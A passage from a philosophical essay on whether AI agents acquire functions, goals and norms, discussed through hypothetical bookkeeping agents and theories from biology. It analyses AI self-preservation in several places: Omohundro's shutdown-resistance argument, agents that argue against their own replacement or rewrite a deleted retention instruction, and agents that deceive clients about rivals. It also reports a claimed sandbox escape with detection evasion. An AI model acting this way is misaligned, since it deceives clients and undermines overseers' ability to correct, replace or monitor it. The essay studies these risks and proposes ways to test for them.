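so the note spreads even though it makes every agent that carries it less successful. Its instruction has a function for the note and works against the agent. Selection would also favor agents that ignored such notes, and the more harm the notes did, the greater that advantage would be. Genomes contain genes that suppress selfish elements for the same reason.

How far one part can benefit at the expense of the others depends on how the whole reproduces. In the champagne grape Pinot meunier, the outermost layer of cells carries a mutation that the inner layers lack. Growers have propagated the grape from cuttings for centuries, and each cutting includes all the layers. As a result, an outer cell of a vine in France is more closely related to an outer cell in New Zealand than to the inner cell beside it. The parts of a bookkeeping configuration may also have different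 ancestors. As long as vendors copy them together, one part can't do well by ruining the rest, but it can if vendors start to swap parts between agents.

A vendor could also stop selection among its own agents. Evolution has done something like this to the cells in our bodies, which Godfrey-Smith describes as partly "de-Darwinized". They still vary and divide, but each body starts from a single cell, and the lineage of a cell that outgrows its neighbors dies with the body unless it gives rise to eggs or sperm. If a vendor started every agent from one master configuration and never copied anything back from agents at work, a habit that one agent picked up would end with that agent. Selection could still act on the master configurations and on the vendors that wrote them.

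### Humans and AI as one unit

Selection can also act on groups whose members have never evolved to work together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put equal amounts of each into 60 small wells, so every well glowed yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used two samples from each to start 60 new ones. When they chose wells at random, the green strain, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. The mixture lasted when they chose the yellowest wells instead.

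The bacteria could not reproduce as a pair on their own. The plate and the researchers supplied the means, an arrangement Rainey calls ecological scaffolding. In *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, Bourrat examines how a group could later produce for itself the properties that the scaffold first imposed.

In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in PNAS whether humans and AI could merge into one evolutionary individual. They open by imagining an AI system that never replicates but spreads through human institutions, advising people and learning from them (reproduced in Bownds, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) calls the idea speculative but lists early signs that Rainey and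 Hochberg see, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out three ways this might happen. In the first, AI systems persist and change which people do well, but don't reproduce. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description. In the second, AI systems form evolving lineages of their own and enter partnerships with people, as two microbes once did to form the complex cell. In the third, parents pass AI systems on to their children. If every child received an AI derived from the ones its parents used, each human-AI pair would have a combined ancestry, and selection could favor some pairs over others.

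Only the second and third routes could give a trait a function for the combination, because the combination never reproduces on the first. But those two routes would be slow if they depended on human generations, while selection among the AIs themselves could go through thousands of generations in the same time.

Companies might acquire functions of their own sooner. Rainey observes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. That could change if an AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods in a form people could copy. A firm might open a branch by installing its AI and hiring people willing to follow its routines. If the branch resembled its parent and opened branches of its own, businesses would be reproducing, and lock-in could acquire a function for the business as a whole.

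People might not be in charge of such a unit. One of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though humans created the AI. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that a combination of humans and AI could be a unit of evolution without being a single mind.

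### A rule for deciding ownership

A function belongs to the level at which differences in the trait cause differences in copying (or, on Garson's theory, in how long things last). To find that level, we can change the trait at one level, hold the others fixed, and check for such differences.

In the market where one vendor uses the odd format in all its agents, that vendor's clients renew at a rate of 95%, and other vendors' clients at 80%. We could place a few odd-format agents with an ordinary vendor, and a few ordinary agents with the odd-format vendor, all running the same model. If clients of the odd-format agents renew at 95% whichever vendor supplies them, and clients of ordinary agents at 80%, the difference comes from the agents. If all the first vendor's clients renew at 95%, whatever the format, the cause is something about the vendor, perhaps a long contract, and the format spreads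 only because that vendor uses it.

The format could also be a group trait, one that keeps clients only when nearly all of a vendor's agents use it. Suppose the vendor's clients trade with one another and stay because their agents can exchange invoices automatically in the shared format. A single agent using that format at another vendor would then keep no more clients than an ordinary one. The differences that mattered would be between vendors, and the function would belong to the vendor, provided that vendors that kept more clients grew or were imitated as a result.

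Whether the function belongs to the model needs a separate test, in which the same configuration runs on different models. If only one of them produces the odd format and keeps clients because of it, and developers reuse that model's weights or training methods because it sells, the function may belong to that model or its family.

In the original bookkeeping example, all the agents had the same vendors and models, and only the format differed. By this rule, keeping clients is a function of the format in the line of agents that share the configuration. A particular agent may lose its first client and never be copied, but its format still has that function. Similarly, a mule usually can't have offspring, but its heart is still for pumping blood because it inherited the heart from animals that reproduced.

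## Is having a function the same as having a goal?

The function of a zebra's stripes is to deter biting flies, but the stripes don't have a goal. The odd record format doesn't have one either, even if its function is to keep clients.

As the philosopher Samir Okasha points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. Only behavior and other processes can have goals. When an animal's behavior has a goal, we can usually call it the animal's goal too. For example, a swallow flies south to reach warmer weather, so the swallow is trying to reach warmer weather. Functions belong to individual traits, so we often can't call them the animal's goals. So even if the format's function is to keep clients, the agent may not be trying to keep them.

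A behavior can also have a goal that differs from its function. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day to stay in roughly constant light, as experiments with lamps can show. Okasha thinks they evolved to do this for some benefit that comes with the right amount of light, such as avoiding predators. If so, their goal is a certain brightness, but the behavior's function is to keep them safe. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent might aim for grateful messages from its client, and this behavior might spread because grateful clients renew.

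### What makes behavior goal-directed

One approach identifies goals by behavior alone. Tugby's *Teleology* describes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's version, which relies on plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it corrects its course when something gets in the way. A homing missile is both, since it turns when its target turns. A coat peg has a function but is neither plastic nor persistent. Both properties come in degrees, and we can test for them without knowing how a system works inside.

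However, a ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom when nudged. Nagel added a condition to exclude such cases, while other philosophers would accept that the ball is goal-directed to a small degree.

Unreachable goals are a more serious problem. A salmon may head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, so its goal can't simply be wherever its journey ends. For reasons like this, Okasha thinks the best hope for a general theory is to look for an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps produce the behavior.

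Clever behavior doesn't prove that such a state exists. Portia spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they seem to study the ground before setting off. But experiments show that they follow a simple rule about the horizontal lines they can see, which leads them to the prey without planning.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a better test. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes that food unappealing. If the rat keeps pressing the lever, it is acting out of habit. If it stops, it was pressing the lever to get something it wanted. Dickinson also required that the animal be able to learn when a different action starts producing the food, but Okasha considers this requirement too strict.

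### Which AI systems pursue goals?

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that some AI systems have goals and others have only functions, depending on how they learned. AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels images, learned from images already labeled correctly. Its function is to classify images, but Butlin thinks it has no goal. Labeling one picture as a panda has no effect on which picture comes next, so AlexNet couldn't learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

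In reinforcement learning, a system gets rewards instead of correct answers, and its actions affect what it faces next. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. It estimates a value, Q, for each action a in each situation s, and after acting it adjusts this estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

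Suppose a bookkeeping agent learned this way and earned a reward of 1 for closing a month's accounts. Asking the client for a missing receipt earns no reward, so its estimated value starts at 0. Once the agent has learned that closing the accounts is worth 1, and if γ is 0.9, the formula for asking gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The value of asking rises, so the agent comes to ask for receipts because this lets it close the accounts later.

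Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and thinks that only systems whose learning involved this sensitivity can be agents with goals. If engineers trained a second program to copy the first one's actions from labeled examples, the copy might behave identically but would not be an agent, because its own training took no account of what its actions led to. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word isn't an agent by this standard either. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks could make it one.

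In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung rates systems on five dimensions rather than drawing a single dividing line. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and the ability to act for reasons. A bookkeeping agent that can send messages and change files has more efficacy than a chatbot that only produces text. But it has little autonomy if it does nothing until somebody gives it a job.

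In Dung's minimal sense, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if saying so helps us predict or understand what it does. A chess program has goals in this sense, because we can often predict its moves by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. Saying that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right doesn't help us predict or understand what it does, so it doesn't have that goal in this sense.

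Dung's stricter sense resembles Dickinson's. It requires a system to represent how good an outcome would be, represent separately which actions lead to it, and use both to choose. DQN doesn't do this, because it stores a value for each action. If high scores stopped mattering, a trained copy of DQN that could no longer learn would keep playing as before. So a system can have goals by Butlin's standard and still work by what Dung calls habit.

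### Why selection need not produce a goal of survival

Biologists often describe evolved behavior as if animals were trying to have as many descendants as possible. They say, for instance, that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. But the bees don't really want this, as Okasha notes, and the explanation describes the function of eating the eggs as if it were their goal.

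Animals that do pursue goals mostly pursue food, mates, warmth and safety, which have usually led to offspring. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because the chick's open mouth and begging calls prompt the feeding whether or not the chick is the warbler's own. Most animals would find it hard to use a goal of leaving descendants, because it takes a long time to find out how many descendants an action has produced.

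The same is true of a bookkeeping agent whose client renews once a year. If it learns on the job, it gets far more feedback from the client's daily messages than from renewals. Selection for renewal could therefore favor an agent that aims at something other than renewal, as long as pursuing that aim usually leads to renewal.

There are at least three possibilities. The agent could have a fixed habit, such as storing records in the odd format. It could have the goal of pleasing its client, or it could have the goal of staying in use. All three might produce the same renewal rate for years, so we would have to change the setting to tell them apart:

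| What changes | Fixed habit | Goal of pleasing the client | Goal of staying in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor converts all records to an open format | Carries on as before | Carries on, unless the client is unhappy | Looks for another way to keep the client |
| The client would be happier with a rival agent and asks for advice | Gives its usual answer | Recommends the rival | Argues against the move |
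| The vendor guarantees the agent's place for five years | Carries on as before | Still tries to please the client | Makes less effort to please the client |

The guarantee works like the unappealing food in Dickinson's test, because pleasing the client no longer helps the agent stay in use. An agent might also want the client to stay with the vendor, whichever agent does the work. To check for this, the vendor could offer the client one of the vendor's newer agents. An agent that cared about the vendor's business would help the client switch, while one that cared about staying in use would discourage it.

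None of these tests is conclusive. An agent that suspected it was being tested might behave differently, and an agent told to be polite might keep pleasing its client without having that goal. But if the agent's memory contains the line "make sure this client renews", the vendor can delete the line and see whether the behavior stops, which is a kind of test researchers can rarely run on animals.

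If all three agents keep 95% of their clients while the odd format works, selection doesn't favor goals over habits. But if a converter appears, agents with only the habit might keep just 80%. Suppose agents with the goal of staying in use find another way to keep half of the clients they would otherwise lose because of the converter. They then keep 87.5%, and their numbers grow by about 9% a year relative to agents with only the habit. Agents that aim to please could do just as well by giving better service. So a changing market favors agents that can pursue an outcome in several ways, but the outcome needn't be their own survival.

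### Boudry's two kinds of goal

Boudry thinks much of the fear of AI comes from using the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature's goals are drives that persist in every context and involve a sense of self and a strong impulse to stay alive. An AI system's goals are narrow, context-dependent targets that somebody programmed into it. It has no self to preserve, and if nobody asks it for anything, it will sit idle forever.

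Boudry makes a similar argument about deception, which in biology means spreading false information in a way that helps one survive or reproduce. A moth with deceptive wing markings knows nothing about them, but its genes benefit because they spread when the markings fool predators. Boudry argues that a language model in use gains no such benefit, since its future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. On this view, the model only appears to deceive, much as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to feel it.

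In the ordinary sense, deceiving someone means trying to give them a false belief. Someone who lies to a friend about a surprise party is deceiving the friend, whether or not the lie helps the liar have children, so reproductive benefit is the wrong test. A moth's markings can have a deceptive function even though the moth isn't trying to give anyone a false belief. An AI could try to do so even if its deception had no such function.

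Whether anything is at stake also depends on the market. If clients renew because a bookkeeping agent exaggerates its rivals' mistakes, and vendors copy the agent's configuration for that reason, the exaggeration helps the configuration spread. By Boudry's standard, the configuration then has an interest in deceiving clients, even if no agent knows it.

Boudry quotes an exchange in which Séb Krier of Google criticized *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, for assuming that advanced AI must come as a unitary entity with its own drives. The group, which forecasts the development of AI, replied that people at the leading AI companies routinely talk about the motivations of AIs because this is "useful and predictive". It added that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals. Boudry says this misses Krier's point, which was about whether any single AI has goals coherent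 enough to make it a unitary agent.

Dung's minimal standard for having goals is that attributing them helps predict behavior, so if the group is right that this works for AIs, they have goals in at least that sense. This standard may also answer part of Krier's objection. Shea points out in *Representation and Agency* (2026) that theories based on behavior already require some coherence. If an agent organized a client's receipts in the morning and scrambled them in the afternoon, supposing that it wanted tidy records wouldn't help us predict what it did. Theories based on inner representations have to require coherence separately, because a system could represent several goals that undermine each other.

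In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as pursuing a goal only if its traits mostly work toward the same end. An ant infected with a liver fluke partly fails this test, since it forages for its own benefit but climbs the grass for the fluke's. Wilson, in a review of the book, objects that people's aims also conflict a good deal, and we still regard them as agents. It seems best to treat coherence as a matter of degree and to ask how long, and in how many settings, a supposed goal predicts what an AI does.

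The period over which AI agents pursue a goal has grown quickly. One reader replied to Boudry that AI had changed within about a year from chatbots into agents that pursue goals for around an hour. Agents can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though the agents may finish sooner. Such tasks usually involve many steps and some failures, so an agent that completes one has to keep working toward the same result and try another method when the first fails.

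This makes Boudry's description of AI goals as "myopic" out of date. Boudry's other points hold up better, because success at long tasks doesn't show that an agent has drives of its own. People still set the task, and the agent may drop the goal as soon as the task is done. Such an agent fits neither of Boudry's two kinds of goal, because it pursues an outcome flexibly and for a long time, but somebody else gave it that outcome.

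Another reader saw something closer to a survival drive in an incident involving OpenAI models. The reader said the models broke out of a sandbox, hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and moved between short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection, and called this "functional self-preservation". But avoiding detection could also help the models finish a task. To tell which it was, we would need to know whether they kept hiding once they had nothing left to finish.

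### Survival as a means

An agent can thus have a reason to protect itself even if selection has never favored self-protection. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued from instrumental convergence that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. More computers and energy would help it play better, so it has a reason to take them. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, since a robot that no longer cared about chess would play less of it.

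Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the idea mathematically. Tarsney imagines an agent that always chooses the option with the best expected result according to its own preferences, which we know nothing about. One position gives the agent more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power.

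Suppose switching off a bookkeeping agent would leave the client's records as they are. If it stays on, it can either leave them alone or reorganize them. If it is equally likely to prefer either result, then half the time it prefers to reorganize the records and so chooses to stay on. The other half of the time, it would get the result it wants either way, so it picks at random between staying on and being switched off. Overall, it chooses to stay on 75% of the time. But when it picks at random, it wouldn't give up even something small to stay on.

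Tarsney also proves a stronger result. If an agent can do better from one position than from another, whatever it wants, it is practically certain to choose the better position. Extra money or computing power might come close to giving an agent this kind of advantage.

Most real choices are harder to rank by power, because each option makes some things possible and rules out others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at one in six each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome does better in the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where the chance of that outcome is a half instead of a third. Tarsney shows that no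 complete ranking by power could predict such choices without some knowledge of what agents want.

The argument is therefore most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control, which nearly any goal would give it a reason to want. It is less predictive when an agent has many powerful rivals, as a bookkeeping agent in a crowded market does, because seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things. Tarsney also doesn't claim that developers will produce agents with random goals, and notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power.

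Whether an agent has a reason to resist shutdown also depends on what its goal is. An agent whose goal is to close the March accounts has no reason to resist once it has closed them. It may have no reason to resist before then either, if it cares only that the accounts get closed and another agent would do it just as well.

### How the two routes could combine

Unlike selection, instrumental convergence can work in a single agent that has never been copied, as long as the agent has a goal and can foresee that shutdown would stop it from achieving that goal. The agent then seeks survival as a means to that goal, whereas selection could make survival an end in itself.

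A vendor could test why an agent wants to survive by offering to replace it with one that would certainly do its job better. The agent should accept if it wants to survive only to get the job done, and refuse if it wants to stay in use for its own sake.

But the means could turn into an end. Suppose one bookkeeping agent in a thousand works out that it can't finish a client's five-year tax plan if the client leaves, and writes "make sure this client renews" in its memory. If these agents keep 95% of their clients at each renewal and the others keep 80%, and vendors copy the agents' memories along with their configurations, more than half of all agents will have that instruction after 41 renewals. Many of them will have inherited it without ever having had a five-year plan to finish, and some may treat keeping the client as a goal in its own right.

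Competition could also make agents behave more like the ones in Omohundro's argument. In the talk, Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles without ending up better off. Rivals can exploit such preferences for money, so economic competition and natural selection tend to remove them. An agent with consistent preferences is better at working out what would serve its goals, including staying in use. However, Tarsney doubts the stronger claim that such pressures will turn any sufficiently optimized agent into one that always maximizes its expected results.

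Selection could instead work against self-protection. If vendors stopped copying any agent that argued against its own replacement, the line about renewals might disappear, at least from agents that acted on it openly. But an agent that had come to treat renewal as a goal in itself would have the same reason to protect that goal as the chess robot has to protect its love of chess. If a vendor deleted the line from the agent's memory, the agent might write it back.

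## Could agents have norms of their own without a history of selection?

Some philosophers think norms, the standards by which a thing can succeed or fail, come from the way a thing maintains itself. An agent that restored a deleted line in its memory would be repairing part of itself, somewhat as skin heals over a cut. Selected-effects theory holds instead that norms come from a history of selection, and critics object that such norms make no difference to the agent now.

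### The accidental duplicate

The philosopher Donald Davidson described the best-known test case, Swampman, in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman's heart pumps as well as anyone's, but Swampman has no ancestors, so selected-effects theory implies that his heart has no function and would not be malfunctioning if it stopped.

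Ruth Millikan accepts that an accidental double has no functions of this kind. Christensen and Bickhard (2002), in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, take this as a reason to reject the theory, because if two things can be physically identical and only one of them has functions, then having a function has no effects.

Selected-effects theorists often distrust the Swampman example because no such creature has ever existed. A similar case is more realistic in software, where two developers can independently write the same short settings file. Suppose one file comes from a line of agents that vendors have copied for years because clients found them hard to leave, and a newcomer wrote the other last week. The files are identical, and both agents keep their clients equally well. On selected-effects theory, only the first agent's settings have the function of keeping clients.

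A defender can accept this. The newcomer's file does not help explain why the format spread, and some important facts about a thing depend on its past. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of its origin, even though it buys as much as a real one.

Christensen and Bickhard have two further objections. The first is that a mutation must be useful to an animal before selection can favor it, and calling something useful already implies a standard. This objection seems weak, because selection needs only a difference in survival or reproduction, whether or not we call it good. The second, which is harder to answer, is that mild shortsightedness and total heart failure are both failures to do what selection favored, and we can't work out from selected-effects theory how much either matters to the animal.

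### Functions from self-maintenance

The main rival is the organizational account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining the system it depends on. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, introduce it with a candle flame. The flame vaporizes wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, so it helps maintain the conditions it needs. But everything in the flame combines to produce a single pattern, so they don't think its components have functions. A cell, by contrast, makes distinct parts that do different jobs. For example, its membrane keeps chemicals at the right concentrations, and its DNA serves as a template for proteins.

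So a part has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the organization of a system.
2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system makes different parts that contribute in different ways.

A heart meets all of these conditions, and Swampman's heart does too once the blood it pumps is keeping its own muscle alive. Food and oxygen help to maintain an animal, but the animal doesn't make them, so Mossio and colleagues call them useful rather than functional. A diseased heart is dysfunctional because the body still maintains it, but it fails to help maintain the body.

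The account also gives some idea of how serious a failure is. Nobody can live without circulating blood, but a person who goes blind can reorganize their life around other senses. In one respect, the account is more permissive than selected-effects theory about what counts as a function, since Mossio and colleagues allow that a heart's thump could acquire a secondary function if doctors used it to keep people alive.

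Christensen and Bickhard leave artifacts for later work, but their contrast between rocks and cells suggests how software might fit in. A rock holds together without doing any work, while a cell falls apart unless it keeps taking in energy and repairing itself. A saved configuration is like the rock, since it can sit on a disk unchanged. Like a cell, a running agent needs constant power, but in the bookkeeping market the vendor provides it.

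Christensen and Bickhard count cities and species as self-maintaining systems, and a vendor's business might be one too. It pays its staff, replaces its servers and produces agents whose fees keep it running. If so, a record format that makes it hard for clients to leave could have that effect as its function for the business, even without a history of selection. The agent would then be something like an organ of the business, with no norms of its own.

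### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) addresses what an agent would need to have its own norms by setting out three conditions that even the simplest agent must meet.

The first requirement, which they call individuality, is that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings without relying on an observer to draw the line. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. In a cell, by contrast, each process depends on at least one of the others, supports at least one, and would run down by itself. A rented bookkeeping agent seems closer to the workplace, because its model serves thousands of other agents, its memory is stored on the vendor's disk, and the vendor decides what to bill as one agent.

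Interactional asymmetry means that the system can change the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other. In a simplified form,

dS/dt = F(S, E, p), dE/dt = G(S, E, p), Δp = H(S),

where S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and p stands for some of the conditions that govern their interaction. The first two equations describe a two-way influence. The third says that the system, at certain times, changes those conditions. Someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips, but the diver's own movements started the fall. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent that answers messages is only taking part in an exchange, but it changes the terms if it arranges for the bank to send statements every morning.

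Normativity requires that these changes serve a norm that arises from the system's own organization. A tremor in someone with Parkinson's disease comes from that person but serves no norm. When a cat warms her kitten, she meets the kitten's need, but the kitten does not act. A bacterium that swims toward food satisfies all three conditions, because it regulates its own movement and will die if it does not eat.

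Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to be alive. They suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity could also sustain themselves and generate norms. But they exclude systems that only meet standards set from outside, such as a program that optimizes a score its designers chose. The Atari-playing program DQN has goals by Butlin's standard but would not be an agent by this one, because its continued existence doesn't depend on how well it plays. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran 2025) still treats agency as a form of organized autonomy, found in systems from protocells to people.

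Selection could easily produce interactional asymmetry in AI agents, because agents that manage their own tools and sources of information can finish more jobs. It could also produce individuality, as it helped to do in living things. But where vendors do all the upkeep, selection may have the opposite effect, because an agent that used computing power to repair itself would cost more than a rival whose vendor did the repairs. Similarly, tapeworms have no gut because their hosts digest their food for them.

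A history of selection can't by itself supply the norm. Vendors may have copied the odd format for thirteen years because clients stayed, but if an agent keeps running as before when a client leaves, the loss doesn't matter to that agent in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense. Selection might produce an agent to which the loss did matter. Even then, the norm would come from how the agent worked, so an exact duplicate with no history would have it too.

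### Bugs that keep themselves going

Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that the organizational account gives functions to too many things. He begins with an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A hose in a laboratory leaks a gas that knocks out any scientist who tries to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but knocking them out isn't its function.

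Mossio and colleagues can exclude the hose because it has no distinct parts that maintain one another. Garson therefore offers panic disorder as a harder case. Someone who has had a panic attack watches for odd bodily sensations and mistakes them for signs of a heart attack, which brings on more panic. They also avoid whatever set off the first attack, so they never learn that it was harmless. The vigilance, the false beliefs and the attacks each help in a different way to keep the disorder going, yet doctors and psychologists call it a dysfunction.

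A bookkeeping agent could get into a similar state. Suppose it wrongly notes in its memory that a client's bank feed is unreliable. It stops using the feed, so it never finds out that the feed works, and it makes mistakes entering the figures from paper statements instead. When the books don't match the bank balance, it blames the feed and adds another note. The notes, the avoidance and the mistakes sustain one another, but the vendor would call this a bug.

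One reply is that only contributions to the whole agent count. Garson objects that organizational theorists also want their account to cover things other than whole organisms, such as parts of ecosystems, so they can't simply rule out smaller systems inside an organism.

Garson accepts that parts of a tumor have functions, even though they harm the patient. Cancer cells vary and compete, and selection among them can favor traits that resist treatment. But a false belief that merely perpetuated itself in one agent's memory would have no function, because it hadn't outcompeted any alternatives.

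Conley doesn't think the panic disorder case is counterintuitive enough to refute the organizational account, especially since Garson argues elsewhere that many mental disorders may be functional and that the delusions of schizophrenia, for example, may have a function. Those functions would be for the person, whereas panic attacks would serve only the disorder, but Conley doubts that this difference can settle the matter. The difference does seem important for AI agents, though, because if any self-perpetuating pattern can have norms, showing that a pattern inside an agent has them doesn't show that the agent does.

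### Is the rival account historical too?

Another reply is that the organizational account also depends on history. Reproduction poses a problem for the account, because sperm doesn't help maintain the animal that makes it and so seems to have no function. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, respond by treating parents and offspring as parts of one larger system that maintains itself over time.

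Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that this turns the account into a historical theory. A particular sperm cell exists because earlier sperm helped the lineage to continue, not because of anything it did itself, and selected-effects theorists cite the same kind of fact. The original complaint then applies to both theories, because a sperm cell would have its function even if it never did anything. They think the point extends to organs such as the heart. If a heart that has just stopped still has the function of pumping, that must be because of what it did earlier.

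Mossio and Saborido replied the same year. Garson describes their version as "atemporal", meaning that a part has its function because of the pattern of dependencies in the whole system, not because of when it contributes. Conley's *Functions and History* (2025) responds to Garson's broader claim that no theory of function is free of history.

Artiga and Martínez seem right that the organizational account needs some history, at least to explain malfunction. But it can need much less history than selection does. A function in an individual agent could depend on that agent's own past, perhaps a few weeks of earning money and paying bills, without any ancestors or rivals. So the theories can still have different implications for a newly built agent.

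### Three agents

Three hypothetical bookkeeping agents all use the odd format. The first is an ordinary rented agent from a new vendor, whose developers came up with the format themselves. The second belongs to a line that vendors have copied for thirteen years because the format keeps clients. Its present vendor pays for everything and repairs whatever breaks. The third is new, has no vendor, and buys the computing it runs on with fees it earns from clients.

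| Question | New rented agent | Agent from a long-selected line | New agent that pays its own bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| On selected-effects theory, is the format for keeping clients? | No | Yes | No |
| On the organizational account, is it for keeping clients? | Perhaps, for the vendor's business | Perhaps, for the vendor's business | For the agent, if paying bills is self-maintenance |
| Does the agent meet the three conditions for agency? | No | No | Only if it maintains itself as a whole |

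Selected-effects theory groups the two new agents together because neither has a history of selection, though Garson would allow the third agent to acquire functions once its traits had helped it outlast a competitor. The organizational account groups the two agents with vendors together because they work in the same way and rely on people to keep them running.

The third agent can seem to have norms of its own. Suppose its computing costs $20 a day and it has $100 saved. If its income falls to $10 a day, it will run out of money in ten days. To keep running for long, it must earn at least $20 a day on average, whether or not anybody wants it to. Failures to meet this norm differ in severity, since one bad day does little harm but a long run of them stops the agent. The norm could also conflict with what clients want. For example, careless work would help the agent survive if it let the agent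 take on more clients and earn more.

### Does paying the bills count?

The test in the organizational account is whether a system produces and maintains its own working parts, and the third agent does little of either. Its developer wrote its instructions, an AI company trained its model, and the hosting company replaces broken disks. Buying its computing isn't itself a problem, since animals don't make their own oxygen either. People also pay others to repair them, but someone who buys an artificial hip still has a body that heals around it. Paying bills is comparable to feeding, but an agent that does only that has no equivalent of growth or healing.

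One could read the condition more loosely. If the hosting company deletes the files of customers who don't pay, the agent's income helps preserve its record format, even though the agent didn't create that format. But Mossio and colleagues say that a system must generate its functional parts as well as maintain them. The agent would come closer to meeting the condition if it also restored damaged memories, rewrote its instructions when they stopped working, and replaced its own tools.

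How the agent manages its money also matters. Suppose its developer wrote a separate program that accepts another job whenever the balance drops below $50. Barandiaran and colleagues wouldn't count this as the agent's own regulation, because a controller that follows a fixed rule regardless of the state of the rest of the agent acts on the agent from outside. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) makes a related criticism of mid-twentieth-century attempts to explain purpose by feedback mechanisms like those in machines, arguing that a goal has to belong to an agent and that feedback alone doesn't provide one.

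The case is weaker still if the developer restarts the agent from a saved copy whenever its money runs out, because going broke is then more like falling asleep than dying. People wrote the rule that made failing Spore.fun agents delete themselves, so it was a standard from outside. An agent that lost its server because it could no longer pay for it would be closer to an animal that starves.

Mossio and colleagues expect their account and selected-effects theory to agree about most traits of living things, because the parts an organism needs for its most basic upkeep are usually old enough for selection to have had time to favor them. The two accounts can easily differ about AI agents, because a vendor can copy an agent for years while doing all of its upkeep, and a developer can build a self-supporting agent that nobody has ever copied.
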